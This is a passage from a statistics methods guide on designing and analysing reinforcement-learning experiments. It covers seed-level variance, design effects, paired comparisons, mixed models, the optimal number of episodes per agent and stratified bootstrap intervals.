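If we treat each agent as one observation, the standard deviation of the five scores is 0.37 and the standard error is 0.37/√5, or 0.166. With five values, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean, which gives 0.676 ± 0.46. The mean is only about one standard error above 0.5 (p = 0.35), so these five agents don't establish that the procedure tends to produce agents that seek gems.

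This t interval runs from 0.21 to 1.14, although no preference score can exceed 1. A t interval extends equally far on both sides of the mean and works best when the scores roughly follow a bell curve. Here three agents score close together near the top and one scores far below, perhaps because the procedure produces separate groups of agents. The upper limit is therefore useless as it stands, but the interval's width is still a much better guide to the uncertainty than ± 0.013.

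The design effect measures how far pooling goes wrong. It depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance in single-episode outcomes that comes from differences between agents. Any two episodes of the same agent then have a correlation of ρ. If a single outcome has variance *V*, the variance of an agent's mean over *E* episodes is

$$\frac{1}{E^2}\left[E\,V + E(E-1)\,\rho V\right] = \frac{V}{E}\,\bigl[1 + (E-1)\rho\bigr]$$

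The first term in the brackets on the left comes from the *E* individual outcomes, and the second comes from the *E*(*E* − 1) ordered pairs of different outcomes. If the episodes were independent, the variance would be *V*/*E*, so the correlation multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (*E* − 1)ρ.

In the example, the variance between agents is about 0.138 and the average variance within an agent is about 0.109, so ρ is 0.138/0.247, or 0.56. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.56, about 560. Dividing 5,000 by 560 gives an effective sample size of about 9, so the 5,000 episodes give an estimate of the procedure's mean about as precise as one from nine episodes, each from a separately trained agent. With only 10 episodes per agent, the effective sample size would have been 8.3, so the other 4,950 episodes increased it by less than one.

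A correlation too small to notice can still matter when there are many episodes. If ρ is 0.01, the design effect for 1,000 episodes per agent is 11, and the pooled interval is too narrow by a factor of 3.3. For one measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, counting rows instead of prompts would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

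In some experiments ρ is close to zero. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* describes a simple check for image classifiers, which is to split the test images into two halves of 5,000 and see whether the networks that do well on one half also do well on the other. With 60,000 networks trained for each of several durations, this correlation nearly disappeared when training was long. The seeds had made almost no consistent difference to accuracy, so pooling would have done little harm. Researchers can split an agent's episodes in the same way. For the five imaginary agents, each agent's two half-scores would agree to within a few points, while scores differ between agents by as much as 85 points.

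### The same agents under both conditions

The example so far has involved a single score, but researchers often want the difference between two test conditions. They can test every agent under both because they change the environment only after training.

Barr and colleagues use a fictional cat-food test to illustrate what this design achieves. On each of 28 days, one of seven cats eats one recipe in the morning and another in the evening, so each cat is tested on four days. The cats eat an average of 92.9 grams of the first recipe and 107.2 grams of the second. A test that treats the 56 meals as independent gives p = 0.09, but the meals come from only seven cats. A cat that eats more of everything doesn't affect the comparison, because it raises both averages equally. But some cats like one recipe better, and a sample of seven may by chance include too many that prefer the same one.

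The same distinction appears in the algebra. Let *S* agents each play *E* episodes under condition A and *E* under condition B. The true preference scores of agent *s* are

$$p_{sA} = \mu_A + u_s + \tfrac{1}{2}v_s, \qquad p_{sB} = \mu_B + u_s - \tfrac{1}{2}v_s$$

where μ_A and μ_B are the averages over all agents the procedure could produce. The term *u_s* is the agent's overall level, meaning how far it lies above or below average in both conditions together. The term *v_s* is the interaction between seed and condition, meaning how far the agent's response to the change departs from the average response. Subtracting one score from the other gives the agent's true difference:

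$$d_s = p_{sA} - p_{sB} = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + v_s$$

The overall level has canceled, but the interaction has not. Its variance across seeds is τ².

The observed difference also contains luck in the episodes. If single outcomes vary by σ_A² under A and σ_B² under B, the two means vary by σ_A²/*E* and σ_B²/*E*. Variances of independent quantities add up even when one quantity is subtracted from the other, so the luck contributes σ²/*E*, with σ² = σ_A² + σ_B² (averaged over agents). Averaging over *S* independent agents divides everything by *S*:

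$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{D}) = \frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2}{S \cdot E}$$

Here σ² must include the variance from both conditions, so entering the variance for only one makes the noise term about half the correct size. Reveron-Fonseca measured a noise variance of 0.078 for one type of network and 0.131 for another. These add up to 0.209, close to the 0.211 measured for the difference between the two networks.

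For example, let τ be 0.20 and σ² be 0.5, its maximum for yes-or-no outcomes. Ten agents with 100 episodes per condition give a variance of 0.004 + 0.0005 and a standard error of 0.067. A hundred times as many episodes would reduce the standard error only to 0.063, because the first term doesn't depend on *E*.

In practice there is no need to know τ² and σ² separately to get the standard error. The researcher computes one difference per agent, takes the standard deviation of these differences and divides by √*S*. Suppose three agents' scores fall from 0.9 to 0.7, from 0.6 to 0.4 and from 0.5 to 0.3. Their levels differ widely, but each score falls by 0.20, and the standard error of the mean drop is zero. If the scores had instead gone from 0.9 to 0.9, from 0.6 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.0, the mean drop would again be 0.20, but with a standard error of 0.15. (Three agents are too few to trust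 either standard error, of course.)

Pooling all the episodes treats these two cases as identical. The resulting interval is too wide in the first case, because it includes differences in level that cancel, and too narrow in the second. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of language models that write code, found that pooling repeated runs misstated the uncertainty by roughly a factor of two in either direction. The paper recommends resampling whole problems instead of single runs and reporting the intraclass correlation with the score.

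The formula also assumes that each episode uses a fresh level. If all agents play the same small set of levels, those levels become a second random factor, as Clark's words were. Using the same levels under both conditions removes their general difficulty from the comparison. Particular levels may still favor one condition, though, and training more agents doesn't reduce the uncertainty this causes.

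### Different agents under each condition

When the condition is part of training, no agent can experience both versions. Langosco and colleagues, for example, needed separate agents to compare CoinRun training with and without randomly placed coins. Each agent's overall level now stays in the comparison. If true scores vary across agents by ω_A² under one condition and ω_B² under the other, and there are *S* agents in each group, the variance of the difference is

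$$\frac{\omega_A^2 + \omega_B^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2}{S \cdot E}$$

Testing the same agents under both conditions replaces ω_A² + ω_B² with τ², which equals ω_A² + ω_B² minus twice the covariance of the two scores. If the standard deviation between agents is 0.20 under both conditions and the correlation between an agent's two scores is 0.75, then τ² is 0.02, while ω_A² + ω_B² is 0.08. Leaving episode noise aside, using separate groups requires four times as many agents per condition for the same precision, and eight times as many in total. The advantage disappears if the correlation is zero, and if it is negative, testing the same agents twice gives a less precise difference.

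Researchers often try to recover the advantage by training both groups with the same seed numbers, but this may achieve very little. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes two networks of different sizes that start from seed 0, each run using one random number generator for both the agent and the environment. The larger network uses more random numbers for its initial weights, so the generators are in different states when training begins, and the agents start in different places and collect very different data. Separate generators for the agent and the environment remove this problem. But *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), which matches four seeds across its training settings, notes that different training images still make the runs diverge.

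In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, using the same seeds in both conditions evidently made the comparison no more precise. He trained a network with memory and one without from each of 30 seeds. Their success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 percentage points across seeds. If sharing a seed had no effect, the difference between the two success rates should have a standard deviation of √(8.7² + 8.2²), or about 12.0 points. The interval he reports for the mean difference, 20.8 to 29.5 points, implies a standard deviation of about 12.2 points.

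Pairing is more likely to help when the runs share something that shapes behavior. Sellam and colleagues compared each of their 25 pretrained models with a further-trained version of itself, so both members of a pair shared the same pretraining. For unrelated groups, they assume a correlation of zero, which is cautious as long as the true correlation isn't negative. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) matched runs more closely in an experiment that rewarded language models at random for their answers to arithmetic problems. In each of 16 pairs of runs, two versions of a model learned from the same stored answers and rewards.

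The 16 runs differed even though they shared the same data. With one set of stored answers, the later version started at 13.5% accuracy and reached 80% in its best run, but the average gain across the 16 runs was 4.5 points. A researcher who had only the best run would have reported a gain of 66.5 points, and further testing of that model would not have corrected this estimate.

### A mixed model

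Instead of reducing each agent to one number, researchers can fit a mixed model to all the episodes at once. The name refers to its mixture of fixed and random effects. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual choice is a logistic mixed model:

$$\log\frac{p_{sc}}{1 - p_{sc}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_c + a_s + b_s x_c$$

Here $p_{sc}$ is the probability that agent *s* reaches the gem first under condition *c*, and $x_c$ is +½ for condition A and −½ for condition B. The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 for a probability of 50%, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%. Every log-odds value corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so the model can't predict a score above 1. The fixed effects β₀ and β₁ are the average level and the average effect of the condition. The random effects *a_s* and *b_s* are agent *s*'s departures from these averages. The model treats them as draws from normal distributions and estimates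 the spread of each.

Suppose the fitted model has β₀ = 0, β₁ = 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for *b_s*. An agent with average values then chooses the gem in 27% of episodes under B and 73% under A. Individual agents' condition effects mostly lie between −0.9 and 4.9, but about 9% are negative, meaning those agents choose the gem less often under A than under B. The 9% depends on the assumption that effects are normally distributed, and a study with ten agents could easily include no such agent. A significant β₁ would show only that the average effect isn't zero.

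The data file has one row per episode. In R notation, which Judd and colleagues also use, the model is `gem ~ condition + (condition | seed)`. Writing `(1 | seed)` instead removes *b_s* and lets only the overall level vary between agents. This amounts to setting τ² to zero, so the standard error shrinks toward zero as episodes accumulate, as it did for the beetle counts. Barr and colleagues describe the false positive rates of such models as potentially "catastrophically high". To judge a study that used a mixed model with a random effect for the seed, readers therefore need to know whether the model allowed the effect of the condition to vary between seeds.

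In simulations, Barr and colleagues found that allowing for this variation reduced power only slightly, even when there was no such variation. With very few seeds, however, the full model becomes unstable, because it has to estimate two variances and a correlation from a handful of agents. Even a plain standard deviation is very uncertain with five values. If they come from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The fitting program may also, by chance, estimate the variance of *b_s* as zero, which makes the interval too narrow again. An agent that always chooses the gem causes another problem, because a probability of 1 has infinite log-odds. Extra episodes don't solve these problems, though they may show that the agent's true probability is slightly below 1. *Reliability and Feasibility of Linear Mixed Models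 in Fully Crossed Experimental Designs* (Scandola and Tidoni, 2024) offers criteria for simplifying models that have too many random effects for the data.

With five or ten agents, one number per agent is usually the better choice. Hurlbert calls this the simplest and least error-prone approach and writes that more elaborate analyses have no more power to detect a treatment effect. Reveron-Fonseca also calculates each comparison once per seed, with the rule that "maps are not replicates". This approach also makes it obvious how small the sample is. Even if all five agents' scores move in the same direction, a two-sided sign test gives p = 2/2⁵ = 0.0625, which is above 0.05. A mixed model is more useful with dozens of seeds, especially if agents have unequal numbers of episodes or if levels are a second random factor.

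### Seeds from a single codebase

A hundred runs that differ only in their seeds still sample just one training program and one set of hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training. *DECoVaC* (2019) proposed a mixed model with random effects for both the hyperparameter configuration and the seed. Differences between programs that implement the same algorithm may matter just as much.

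Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, compared five widely used implementations of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They gave all five the same hyperparameters and used each to train five agents per game on 56 Atari games. The trained agent beat a professional human tester in half of the runs with three of the implementations, but in fewer than 15% of the runs with the other two. Training more seeds with a single implementation would not have revealed this difference.

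The three better implementations performed about equally well overall but differed significantly in nine games. In 56 tests at the 0.05 level, chance alone would produce about three such differences. Some of the nine may therefore be false positives, but five have p-values below 0.005. Hundal and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to one implementation's longer limit on episode length. When they set the same limit for every implementation, the differences in three games disappeared. In Atlantis, that implementation's mean score fell from 2.09 million to 0.85 million, close to the other two.

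They also repeated part of an earlier study that had recommended hyperparameters for DDPG, another algorithm, but used a different implementation. Two of the three recommendations no longer held. The larger network recommended by the original study did no better than a medium-sized one, and leaving the rewards unscaled no longer had an advantage. The recommended batch size again performed best. A literature search by Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers that had treated implementations as interchangeable.

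These experiments measured game scores, so they don't show how much an agent's choice between a line and a gem depends on the codebase. If it does depend on the codebase, the variance formula needs an extra term for claims about an algorithm in general. That term is κ²/*C*, where κ² is the variance across implementations of the true difference between conditions, and *C* is the number of implementations tested. With one implementation, the term is κ² however many agents the researcher trains, and the data contain no information about its size. Researchers can avoid the term by limiting the claim to PPO as a particular library implements it with particular settings. The codebase is then a fixed factor, and the seeds are a proper sample of what the claim covers.

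## How should effort be divided between seeds, levels and episodes?

Running a test episode takes far less compute than training a new agent, but adding episodes reduces only part of the uncertainty. To divide compute well, a researcher needs to know how much each source of variation contributes and how much compute it takes to average it out.

### Generalizability theory

Psychologists who study educational tests face the same problem. A student's essay grade depends on the essay, the topic, the examiner and the day. In 1963, Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced generalizability theory, which calls conditions such as topic and examiner "facets" and splits the variance of the scores by source. A G-study estimates the variance from each source. A D-study (D for decision) then uses these estimates to predict how precise the scores would be under another design, for example with two examiners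 instead of one.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates the method with simulated data. Three language models grade 120 short texts, using four wordings of the same instructions, and repeat each grade five times. The repeated grades agree closely, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the models rank the texts differently, so if the scores must hold for other models and wordings, the reliability of a single grade is only 0.74. Repeating the grade five times raises this to 0.78, while four grades from two models and two wordings give 0.88.

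Measured preferences can depend heavily on a facet that most studies hold constant. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five prompt formats to ask language models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down. Of the variance that seemed to distinguish one model's preferences from another's, 87.6% depended on the combination of model, format and outcome. Hung estimates that a study would need about 38 formats to reach a reliability of 0.80, though this estimate rests on only five models because the other three gave too few usable answers. In the maze experiments, the pair of objects is a similar facet, because agents that behaved alike when tested with the red line behaved differently with the green line.

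For agents tested on generated levels, let $y_{s\ell r}$ be the outcome when the agent from seed *s* plays level *ℓ* for the *r*-th time, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The usual model is

$$y_{s\ell r} = \mu + a_s + b_\ell + (ab)_{s\ell} + e_{s\ell r}$$

Here μ is the overall mean, $a_s$ is how far this agent's average lies above or below it, and $b_\ell$ is how easy the level is for all agents. The term $(ab)_{s\ell}$ is the interaction between seed and level: some agents find a particular level easier than other agents do. The last term is evaluation noise. Each term has its own variance, and with *S* seeds, *L* shared levels and *R* attempts per level, the variance of the mean score is

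$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{level}}}{S L} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{S L R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{level}}}{L}$$

Adding seeds reduces every term except the last, which matters only for claims about new levels, and adding levels reduces every term except the first. Replaying the same levels reduces only the noise term, so if all episodes take the same resources, an episode on a new level is always at least as useful as a replay. Replays are still worth including in a pilot study, because without them you can't separate noise from the seed-by-level interaction.

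The same model applies to the difference between two test conditions, with the difference in outcomes in place of each outcome. The seed variance of that difference is the τ² from the previous section.

### Thirty pairs of agents

Reveron-Fonseca used this model to compare his two networks, one with memory and one without. The agent sees a 5 × 5 part of a 7 × 7 grid and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball, with a green key as a distractor. He tested all 60 agents, two from each of the 30 seeds, on the same 64 levels. He then repeated the tests three times with new random numbers for the agents' choice of actions. The whole study took about 6.5 hours on a laptop.

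The agents with memory succeeded in 84.0% of episodes and those without in 58.9%, a gap of 25.1 percentage points. The agent with memory did better on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the other. Repeating the tests left both averages almost unchanged, but individual agents' scores moved. Scores from two evaluations of the same agents correlated at 0.81 for those with memory and 0.70 for those without.

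For the network without memory, the variances for a single episode were 0.003 for the seed, 0.091 for the level, 0.018 for the interaction and 0.131 for noise. The seed matters more to an agent's score, which is an average over 64 episodes. Averaging reduces noise's contribution to the variance between agents' scores to 0.131/64, or 0.002, while the seed still contributes its full 0.003. Noise therefore accounts for 37% of the variance between the scores of different seeds, compared with 16% for the network with memory and 25% for the gap between the two networks.

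Reveron-Fonseca examined two other common measures. One is the area under the learning curve, which is roughly the agent's average success over the whole of training, measured on 32 validation levels. The other is whether the agent "acquired" the task, meaning that its validation success was at least 75% in two consecutive checks. The table gives the number of seed pairs needed to detect a gap with 80% power, first with one evaluation per agent and then with three.

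| Measure of the gap | Share of noise | Pairs for a 10-point gap | Pairs for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success | 25% | 11, or 9 with three evaluations | 43, or 36 |
| Area under the learning curve | 19% | 3, or 2 | 9, or 8 |
| Acquired the task | 76% | 93, or 46 | 369, or 183 |

Extra evaluations only slightly reduce the number of seeds needed for final success, because most of the variation in final success comes from real differences between agents, but they halve the number needed for the verdict.

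The area under the curve seems to need the fewest pairs, but the rows aren't directly comparable because the two networks differed by 25.1 points in final success and only 5.8 points in area. By the same formula, detecting these gaps would take about 2 pairs with final success and 6 or 7 with area.

### Why yes-or-no verdicts are so noisy

Twenty-six of the 30 agents with memory acquired the task, and none of those without it did. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved versions of the 30 agents with the same weights but new random numbers, the verdict changed for 8 of them. The estimate that 76% of the verdict's variance is noise is uncertain because 30 yes-or-no values contain little information. The interval for the real variance between seeds includes zero.

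A threshold magnifies small differences in success rate near it and hides large ones elsewhere. An agent whose true success rate is exactly at the threshold passes about half the time, so one or two episodes can change the verdict. Agents that succeed in 80% and 100% of episodes may get the same verdict.

Labeling an agent "pursues A" or "pursues B" has the same problem. Suppose every agent a procedure produces has a 55% chance of choosing the gem over the line in each episode, and a researcher labels each agent by its majority choice over 20 episodes. About 59% of the agents will be labeled gem-seekers, 25% will be labeled line-seekers, and 16% will tie. The researcher may conclude that the seed decides which goal an agent learns, even though all the agents have the same preference. If the chance were 95%, practically every agent would get the correct label.

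Yes-or-no labels lose information even without evaluation noise. Suppose the agents' true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation ω, the cutoff is at its center, and a change in training raises all scores by a small amount *d*. This moves a fraction of about 0.40 *d*/ω of the agents across the cutoff. The label's standard deviation is 0.5, so the effect measured in standard deviations shrinks from *d*/ω to 0.80 *d*/ω. Detecting the effect from labels therefore takes 1/0.80², or about 1.6, times as many agents as detecting it from the true scores.

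The loss is much smaller if agents fall into two groups, one near 5% and one near 95%, because hardly any agents are then close to the cutoff. Researchers can check this by plotting the scores before labeling the agents. If they need labels, they can add a third category for agents too close to the cutoff to call, and report how many labels change on a second test with new episodes. The comparison between conditions should still use the scores themselves.

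### Claims about new levels

Because all 60 agents played the same 64 levels, the levels are a second random factor, like Clark's words.

Reveron-Fonseca calculated how many seed pairs are needed to estimate the gap with a 95% interval of ±5 points. A claim about these 64 levels needs 21 pairs, and a claim about levels of this kind in general needs 178. No number of seeds achieves this precision for the success rate of the network without memory, because the level term alone gives a standard error of √(0.091/64), or 3.8 points, and so an interval of at least ±7.4 points.

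Adding levels solves the problem with far less effort. The figures of 178 and 21 imply a level variance of about 0.037 for the gap. With the same formula, doubling the shared levels from 64 to 128 reduces the number of pairs needed from 178 to a little over 30.

Seeds also don't need to share levels if an algorithm can generate as many as the researcher wants. If each seed pair gets its own 64 levels, the variation due to which levels are drawn averages out over seeds as well as levels, and the last term of the formula becomes $\sigma^2_{\text{level}}/(SL)$. About 22 pairs then give ±5 points for new levels, nearly as few as for the fixed set. But individual agents become harder to compare than in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, where all agents played the same levels.

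### The cheapest number of episodes

Suppose that training one agent costs $c_t$, and that one episode under each of two test conditions costs $c_e$ in total. With *E* episodes per condition, a budget *B* pays for $S = B/(c_t + E c_e)$ agents. If every agent plays fresh levels, the variance of the mean difference is $(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/E)/S$, as in the previous section. Here σ² covers everything that varies from episode to episode, including the levels. Substituting for *S* gives

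$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{1}{B}\left(c_t\tau^2 + c_e\sigma^2 + E\,c_e\tau^2 + \frac{c_t\sigma^2}{E}\right)$$

Only the last two terms depend on *E*. One grows with *E* and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$E^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_e}\times\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}}$$

The budget has dropped out, so a researcher with more money should train more agents but play the same number of episodes with each.

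For example, suppose training takes 40 minutes, as in the small maze, and a pair of episodes takes one second. With the values used earlier, τ = 0.20 and σ² = 0.5, the best number of episodes is √(2,400 × 12.5), or about 173. The table shows what other choices would achieve in 70 hours of computing.

| Episodes per condition | Agents | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 104 | 0.029 |
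| 100 | 100 | 0.021 |
| 173 | 97 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.045 |

Anything from about 100 to 350 episodes per agent is practically as good as the optimum, so the precise value of *E*\* matters little. But playing 10,000 episodes with each of 20 agents would waste most of the budget.

Survey statisticians use the same formula to decide how many people to interview in each area. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, report that in eight countries, adding an area cost between 10 and 52 times as much as adding an interview, and the best number of women to interview per area was between 13 and 47. They write the variance ratio as (1 − ρ)/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between people in the same area.

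Training an agent can take far more computing than running 52 episodes. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, training a pair of agents took about 11 minutes and replaying 2,208 episodes took about one minute, so training a pair took roughly as long as replaying 12,000 pairs of episodes. For the gap on his fixed levels, σ² is 0.211 and τ² is about 0.010, which gives an *E*\* of around 500 episodes per agent. He played 64 per agent in the main test, which takes about 23% more computing than *E*\* would to reach the same precision.

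The variance ratio can differ greatly between tasks. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) reports both variances for an agent that learns to control simulated bodies from images. The ratio of episode variance to variance between training runs was 0.02 in a walking task and 5 in a reaching task. Each training run lasted 1,000 episodes, so if a test episode takes as much compute as a training episode, *E*\* is about 5 for walking and 71 for reaching.

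Bjorck and colleagues tested each agent in ten episodes and concluded that more would bring only minor gains. They are clearly right about walking. Even for reaching, 100 episodes instead of ten would have reduced the standard error by only about a sixth, but that gain would take little compute. Ninety extra test episodes add about 9% to the compute for a run, whereas getting the same precision from more seeds would take 43% more runs.

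When training is fast, more of the effort should go to seeds. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce power-grid simulations that run entirely on a graphics processor in *PowerZooJax*. They train five seeds per task and test each in 10 to 50 episodes, which is a common design. But training on their fastest task takes 32 seconds, so training 100 seeds on it would have taken less than an hour.

With too few seeds, adding episodes may never give enough power. The same limit applies to medical trials that assign whole clusters of patients, such as clinics or villages, to a treatment. According to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, a trial with five clusters per group can't reach 80% power for an effect of half a standard deviation if the correlation within clusters exceeds 0.079, even with infinitely many patients in each cluster. This also applies to five separately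 trained agents per condition, and the correlation between episodes of one agent can be much higher than 0.079. It was 0.56 for the five imaginary agents in the previous section.

The formula requires rough values of τ² and σ², which can come from a pilot with several seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that the spread across test prompts can't stand in for the spread across training runs when calculating the number of seeds. The observed variance between agents also includes noise from the limited number of episodes, which has to be subtracted. For example, suppose ten pilot agents each play 50 episodes per condition. If their differences between conditions have a variance of 0.05 and σ² is 0.5, the estimate of τ² is 0.05 − 0.5/50, or 0.04. An estimate from ten agents is imprecise, but it is usually good enough for choosing *E*\*,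 which depends only on the square root of the ratio and has a flat optimum. The number of seeds is much more sensitive to an error in τ².

### Reusing levels and random numbers

A comparison becomes more precise if both sides are tested under the same randomness, a method simulation researchers call common random numbers. *DC-Ada* (2026), for instance, describes a program that adjusts how robots process their sensor data by trying small changes and keeping only those that improve the robots' performance. The program tests the old and new settings under the same environmental randomness, so that an easy environment is less likely to make a bad change look good.

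For a trained agent, the simplest application is to use the same levels under both test conditions. Suppose instead that one group of agents played one set of 64 levels and a second group played another, and that every agent had the level variance of Reveron-Fonseca's network without memory. The levels alone would give the difference between the groups a standard error of √(2 × 0.091/64), or 5.3 points, however many agents there were. When generating levels takes almost no compute, a good default is to draw new levels for each agent and use each level under both conditions.

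Sharing the random numbers that select the agent's actions may help less. Reveron-Fonseca did this for two networks, but the noise in the gap between them was as large as their individual noise added together. Once the networks choose different moves, they are in different situations, and the same random number no longer has the same effect.

### Reusing training seeds

If the two conditions differ in training, researchers can train one agent per condition from each seed. Let $\omega_A$ and $\omega_B$ be the standard deviations of the scores across seeds, and *r* the correlation between the two scores from the same seed. With *S* pairs,

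$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\omega_A^2 + \omega_B^2 - 2r\,\omega_A\omega_B}{S}$$

With unrelated seeds, the last term in the numerator is zero. If the two standard deviations are equal, pairing improves precision as much as multiplying the number of agents by 1/(1 − *r*). This factor is 2 for a correlation of 0.5 and 10 for a correlation of 0.9.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared two versions of a simulated economy in which a government and 100 households learn by reinforcement learning. The government sets taxes in both versions, and in one it can also pay a universal basic income. Sharma ran both versions from the same 22 seeds, with three different objectives for the government. Across seeds, the correlations between the two versions were 0.68 to 0.99 for economic output and wealth inequality.

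With one of these objectives, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. The paired 95% interval runs from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as unrelated gives an interval from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma would have needed about 20 times as many runs to get the narrower interval without pairing.

Sharma suggests that each seed leads the government toward one of a few tax regimes, and that adding the basic income only modifies that regime. Economic output typically differed far less between the two versions from the same seed than between seeds, which supports this explanation. But this evidence comes from one simulator and one kind of change, and sharing training seeds brought no such benefit in Reveron-Fonseca's comparison of two networks.

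To test more directly whether a shared start makes runs alike, Bjorck and colleagues trained pairs of agents with the same initial weights and initial experience but independent randomness afterwards. Across ten pairs per task, the correlation between the two scores stayed around zero. A likely reason is that even an extremely small disturbance early in training reliably makes two otherwise identical runs diverge, as Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect*. A new reward or network is a much larger disturbance.

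A program that draws all its random numbers from one generator can also lose the benefit of a shared seed, as in the earlier example of two networks of different sizes. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) compares sharing a seed in this way with matching the random numbers event by event, in a simulation of births and maternal deaths. Matching gave higher correlations between runs. They were also higher when the simulated treatment reached 10% of the population than when it reached 90%, because a smaller intervention changes less of the simulated history.

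Pairing makes the confidence interval somewhat wider if the correlation turns out to be zero. With five pairs, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side, compared with 2.31 for two unrelated groups of five, so it is about 20% wider. This is because the paired analysis has only five differences from which to estimate the spread. With 30 pairs, the difference in width is negligible.

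Kwok and colleagues also found that the effect of small disturbances shrinks rapidly as training goes on. This suggests that when the change of interest comes late in training, a researcher can keep the correlation high by training an agent most of the way, copying it, and finishing the two copies under different conditions. The researcher still needs to repeat this with many separately trained agents.

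## Which intervals and summary scores should be reported from a few runs?

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran the TRPO algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run forward, using the same hyperparameters and a different seed each time. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t test averaged over all of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

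There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five. If we rank the splits by the difference between the group means, the six most extreme count as significant at the 0.05 level, whatever the ten scores are. The experiment therefore shows that groups of five can produce a convincing false difference, but not how often they do. The curves also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because all the points on a curve come from the same five agents.

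Henderson and colleagues suggested reporting bootstrap intervals, which they calculated from five runs per algorithm. On Hopper, another simulated robot, TRPO had a mean return of 2,965 with an interval from 2,854 to 3,076, while DDPG had a mean of 1,632 with an interval from 607 to 2,370. An interval is also more informative than a p-value when a test finds no significant difference. On a walking task, the interval for the difference between DDPG and a third algorithm, ACKTR, ran from −81% to 112%, so the runs hardly narrowed down which algorithm was better or by how much. A reader who saw only the p-value of 0.33 could easily conclude that the two were equally good.

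### One hundred runs per game

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how misleading a few runs can be. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark in which a separate agent learns each of 26 Atari games from only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. They trained each of five published algorithms 100 times on every game. In all they trained 18,200 agents, which took 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time.

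They tested each agent in 100 episodes and rescaled its average score so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. They then repeatedly drew small sets from the 100 runs to see what a researcher with only 3, 5 or 10 runs might have reported. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had used 3 or 5 runs. These papers typically averaged the runs for each game and reported the median of the 26 averages as a single number, or point estimate, without an interval.

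These medians varied so much from one set of runs to another that some published comparisons were probably wrong. For example, the algorithm OTR scored higher than DER in the published figures, but the 100 runs suggest that DER may be better. Many researchers assumed that 20 or 30 runs would be enough, but it took 50 to 100 to narrow the uncertainty in a median to a useful size. Agarwal and colleagues also compared two sets of runs of the same algorithm after raising all the scores in one set by a known percentage. With medians, they needed 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement.

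The median of a few runs can also be biased, meaning that it is wrong on average. Suppose an algorithm plays three games. It always scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. On the third it scores 0 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth, which averages 0.5. The true median of the three averages is 0.5. A researcher with one run per game will get a median of 0 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.1. In the Atari data, the expected median of an algorithm called SPR changed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a rival.

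Some papers also scored their own algorithm more generously than the one they compared it with. The CURL paper reported the algorithm's best result from ten evaluations during training. If the ten evaluations differ only by chance, the best is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER, an algorithm CURL was compared with, in the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published result. A researcher makes the same mistake by testing an agent's goal at ten points in training, or with ten pairs of objects, and reporting the strongest preference.

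### The stratified bootstrap

Since few researchers can afford 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval that shows how uncertain the result is. For *N* runs on each of *M* games, the procedure is as follows:

1. For each game, draw *N* scores at random from that game's *N* scores, with replacement, so that some scores appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Compute the summary score, such as the mean, from all *M* × *N* drawn scores.
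3. Repeat the first two steps many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions for most summaries.
4. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

The bootstrap is "stratified" because it resamples each game separately, so every game keeps its weight in the summary.

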